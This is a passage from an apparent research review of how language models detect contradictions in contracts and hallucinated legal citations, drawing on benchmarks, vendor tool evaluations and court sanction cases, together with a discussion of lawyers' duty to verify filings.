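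| Clause conflict | Article 10 forbids early termination, and article 11 allows it. | 49.2 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

GPT-4o found 43% of the clause conflicts and Qwen3-14B found 17%. These percentages are rough because, judging from the recall values, the whole benchmark has only about 70 clause conflicts, and GPT-4o's test apparently had fewer. GPT-4o found 60% of the inconsistent figures, but only about one in ten of those it reported was a real error. Further training on similar errors raised Qwen3-14B's score for contradictory times from 46.1 to 67.3, but raised its score for clause conflicts only from 25.5 to 29.4.

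Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents scored 63.6 overall, compared with 48.3 for GPT-4o. Most of the tested models are now well over a year old. GPT-5 did best on a separate set of 56 English documents, with an F1 of 53.4.

The way the researchers planted the errors limits what these scores show about distant clauses. Articles 10 and 11 in the example are adjacent, so a verifier that remembers only the previous clause could catch the conflict before the generator moved on. He, Gu and colleagues do not report how many conflicts were far apart or score those separately, so the score for distant clauses could be much lower than 49.2. In a comparison of prompts, the best whole-document method averaged 30.6 and the best piece-by-piece method averaged 28.9. The researchers attribute the advantage to errors that span the document, but the gap is so small that either few of the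 errors required distant text or the models made little use of it. The conflicts that Fukui planted in a software license were all between distant sections.

The models had to recognize wrong legal references from memory, but a verifier with access to the statute could check each reference as soon as the generator wrote it.

Another benchmark, CLAUSE, consists entirely of contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a model to introduce flaws into about 7,500 versions of US contracts. Some flaws contradicted another part of the contract and others contradicted the law. In the simplest test, models judged whether each altered or unaltered contract contained any discrepancy. On one of the two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 90% of the contracts with a planted inconsistency between clauses. Its precision of 48% implies that it also flagged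 about 95% of the unaltered ones, so a verifier like this would reject nearly every contract. Some of the flags on unaltered contracts may be right, since real contracts have flaws of their own.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted each flaw separately. They suggest that future benchmarks cover cases where an ambiguous definition causes an inconsistency elsewhere, which are similar to the three clauses of the hosting contract. *LegalWiz* (2025) also consists of contradictory pairs. In its single-document test, a model trained to judge entailment found 82% of the contradictions, but only 37% of its reports were right. Neither benchmark measures whether a model can find a conflict that arises only when three clauses are read together.

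Omissions can cost as much as contradictions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, the indirect losses that follow from a breach. The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract fee. As with the blood test in the discharge summary, only a check of the finished document against a list of required clauses could have confirmed this omission.

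### Does the authority exist, and does it support the point?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from early versions were false, compared with 1.2% from the best version from mid-2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1, the newest tested. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would contain at least one false citation 31% of the time at the 1.2% rate and 87% of the time at GPT-5.1's rate. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

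The researchers then planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors without tools and 84% when it could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. With these tools, it found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented decisions, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Only 41% of its reports were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found fewer errors (63%) when running Opus 4.8, but 76% of its reports were right.

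Gaps in the CourtListener database explain many of the mistakes. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. About a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. In segment-by-segment generation, such gaps would lead the generator to favor cases in the database over real but obscure ones, even when the obscure cases fit the argument better.

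Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed this obstacle by giving the model the text of the cited authority, or only the cited page if the citation named one. Verma took real citations and replaced the case with an unrelated one, replaced it with another case from the same document, or changed only the page number. These are some of the results for citations in court opinions:

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Other case from the document caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged |
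|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

All 14 configurations were good at noticing when a citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they often accepted it because the page discussed the same topic, even though it did not support the claim. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page raised detection by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions, but it also raised false alarms. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels for 88% of a small sample of these citations, so a few of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, and the true rates may be somewhat better than those in the table.

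An error can be confined to one segment and still be hard to detect. Checking for a wrong page number in a citation before the next segment is written has little advantage over checking after the last one, since the verifier reads the same page either way. Early checking helps mainly when an argument builds on the citation. If three pages of a brief apply a decision that does not exist, deleting the citation at the end leaves an argument with no basis.

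### Tests of legal research tools

Legal publishers responded to invented cases by connecting models to their own databases, and some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI, the most accurate, answered 65% of questions accurately. One of its wrong answers applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The decision behind that standard is real, so checking only whether the case exists would not have caught the error.

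These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the study began before the publishers released their current tools. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, put 200 questions about US law to three specialized products and ChatGPT in July 2025. The specialized products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the sources they cited, the specialized products scored six points higher on average. The overall score combined accuracy, sources and presentation. The four products scored 74% to 78% overall, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. All but one participant did worse on questions involving the law of several jurisdictions.

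The two sets of figures are not comparable, because the questions and the scoring differ. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. The published scores may therefore make the industry's tools look better than they are. Both tests scored answers to single questions, so neither measures how errors add up over a long brief.

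### What went wrong in court

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about filings that contained invented or false material from AI. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports that the number had risen to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely.

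Courts differ in which errors they count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which the judge counted only citations that were completely made up and left out real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely misdescribed. The misdescribed holdings may be the more dangerous errors because checking that the case exists does not reveal them.

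Some of the rulings involve errors that a simple check would have caught. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The court entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay almost $39,000 in fees and costs. Looking up each case before writing the next paragraph would have exposed all 14. The fake cases were still in the brief after three reviews, which suggests that the AI tools either never searched a case database or produced warnings that he ignored.

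In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had drafted an appeal brief with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialized legal tool. Every authority cited was real, so checking only that each one existed would have revealed no errors. But three quotations appeared in none of the cited sources, and the brief described one decision as reversing a longer sentence that it had actually upheld. A program that searches each source for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations. Catching the misstated outcome would have required a verifier that could understand the decision.

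Software that checks a draft segment by segment must also check any corrections, as a Louisiana case shows. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first version of a motion, and the lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports.

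### The duty to read

US lawyers have to verify what they file, whatever tools they use. In federal courts, Rule 11 makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which states base their own, require competence (Rule 1.1), honesty towards the court (Rule 3.3) and supervision of assistants who are not lawyers (Rule 5.3). In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that the lawyer fell short by leaving supervision of the AI's output to "staff". One state now also requires filings to include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

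A verifier's approval does not satisfy these duties. The *Flycatcher* court held that the lawyer would have violated Rule 11 merely by submitting cases he had not read, even if his whole explanation were true. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which the court treated duties under Rule 11 as ones a lawyer cannot delegate. A lawyer who cannot delegate them to a colleague probably cannot delegate them to a program either.

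Having several reviewers can also make each one less careful. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over a filing in which opposing counsel found 14 citations that did not support the text. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the partner had used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review the work. The lead lawyer did not think the final review included checking the cases. A verifier that approves every segment could likewise lead everyone who reads the draft afterward to assume that checking it is not their job.

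Lawyers responsible for the same brief may not be punished equally. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility.

A verifier can still save a lawyer work, but its verdicts are a poor guide to which citations the lawyer can skip. Suppose a brief has 60 citations, three of them to the wrong page, and the verifier performs like Gemini 3.1 Pro in Verma's test. On average, it would flag 1.7 of the three errors and about six of the correct citations. A lawyer who read only those roughly eight citations would miss an average of 1.3 errors. A safer design would show the relevant passage next to every citation, so the lawyer could check all 60 faster.

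Rule 11 does not apply to a contract between two companies, but a lawyer's duty of competence does. As the hosting contract shows, reading clauses one by one is not enough, even for a careful lawyer. A better test is to take a specific event, such as a two-day failure that costs the customer £2 million, calculate the payment under the complete contract, and compare it with what the client agreed to. Software could run the same test in the final check if it has the client's instructions.
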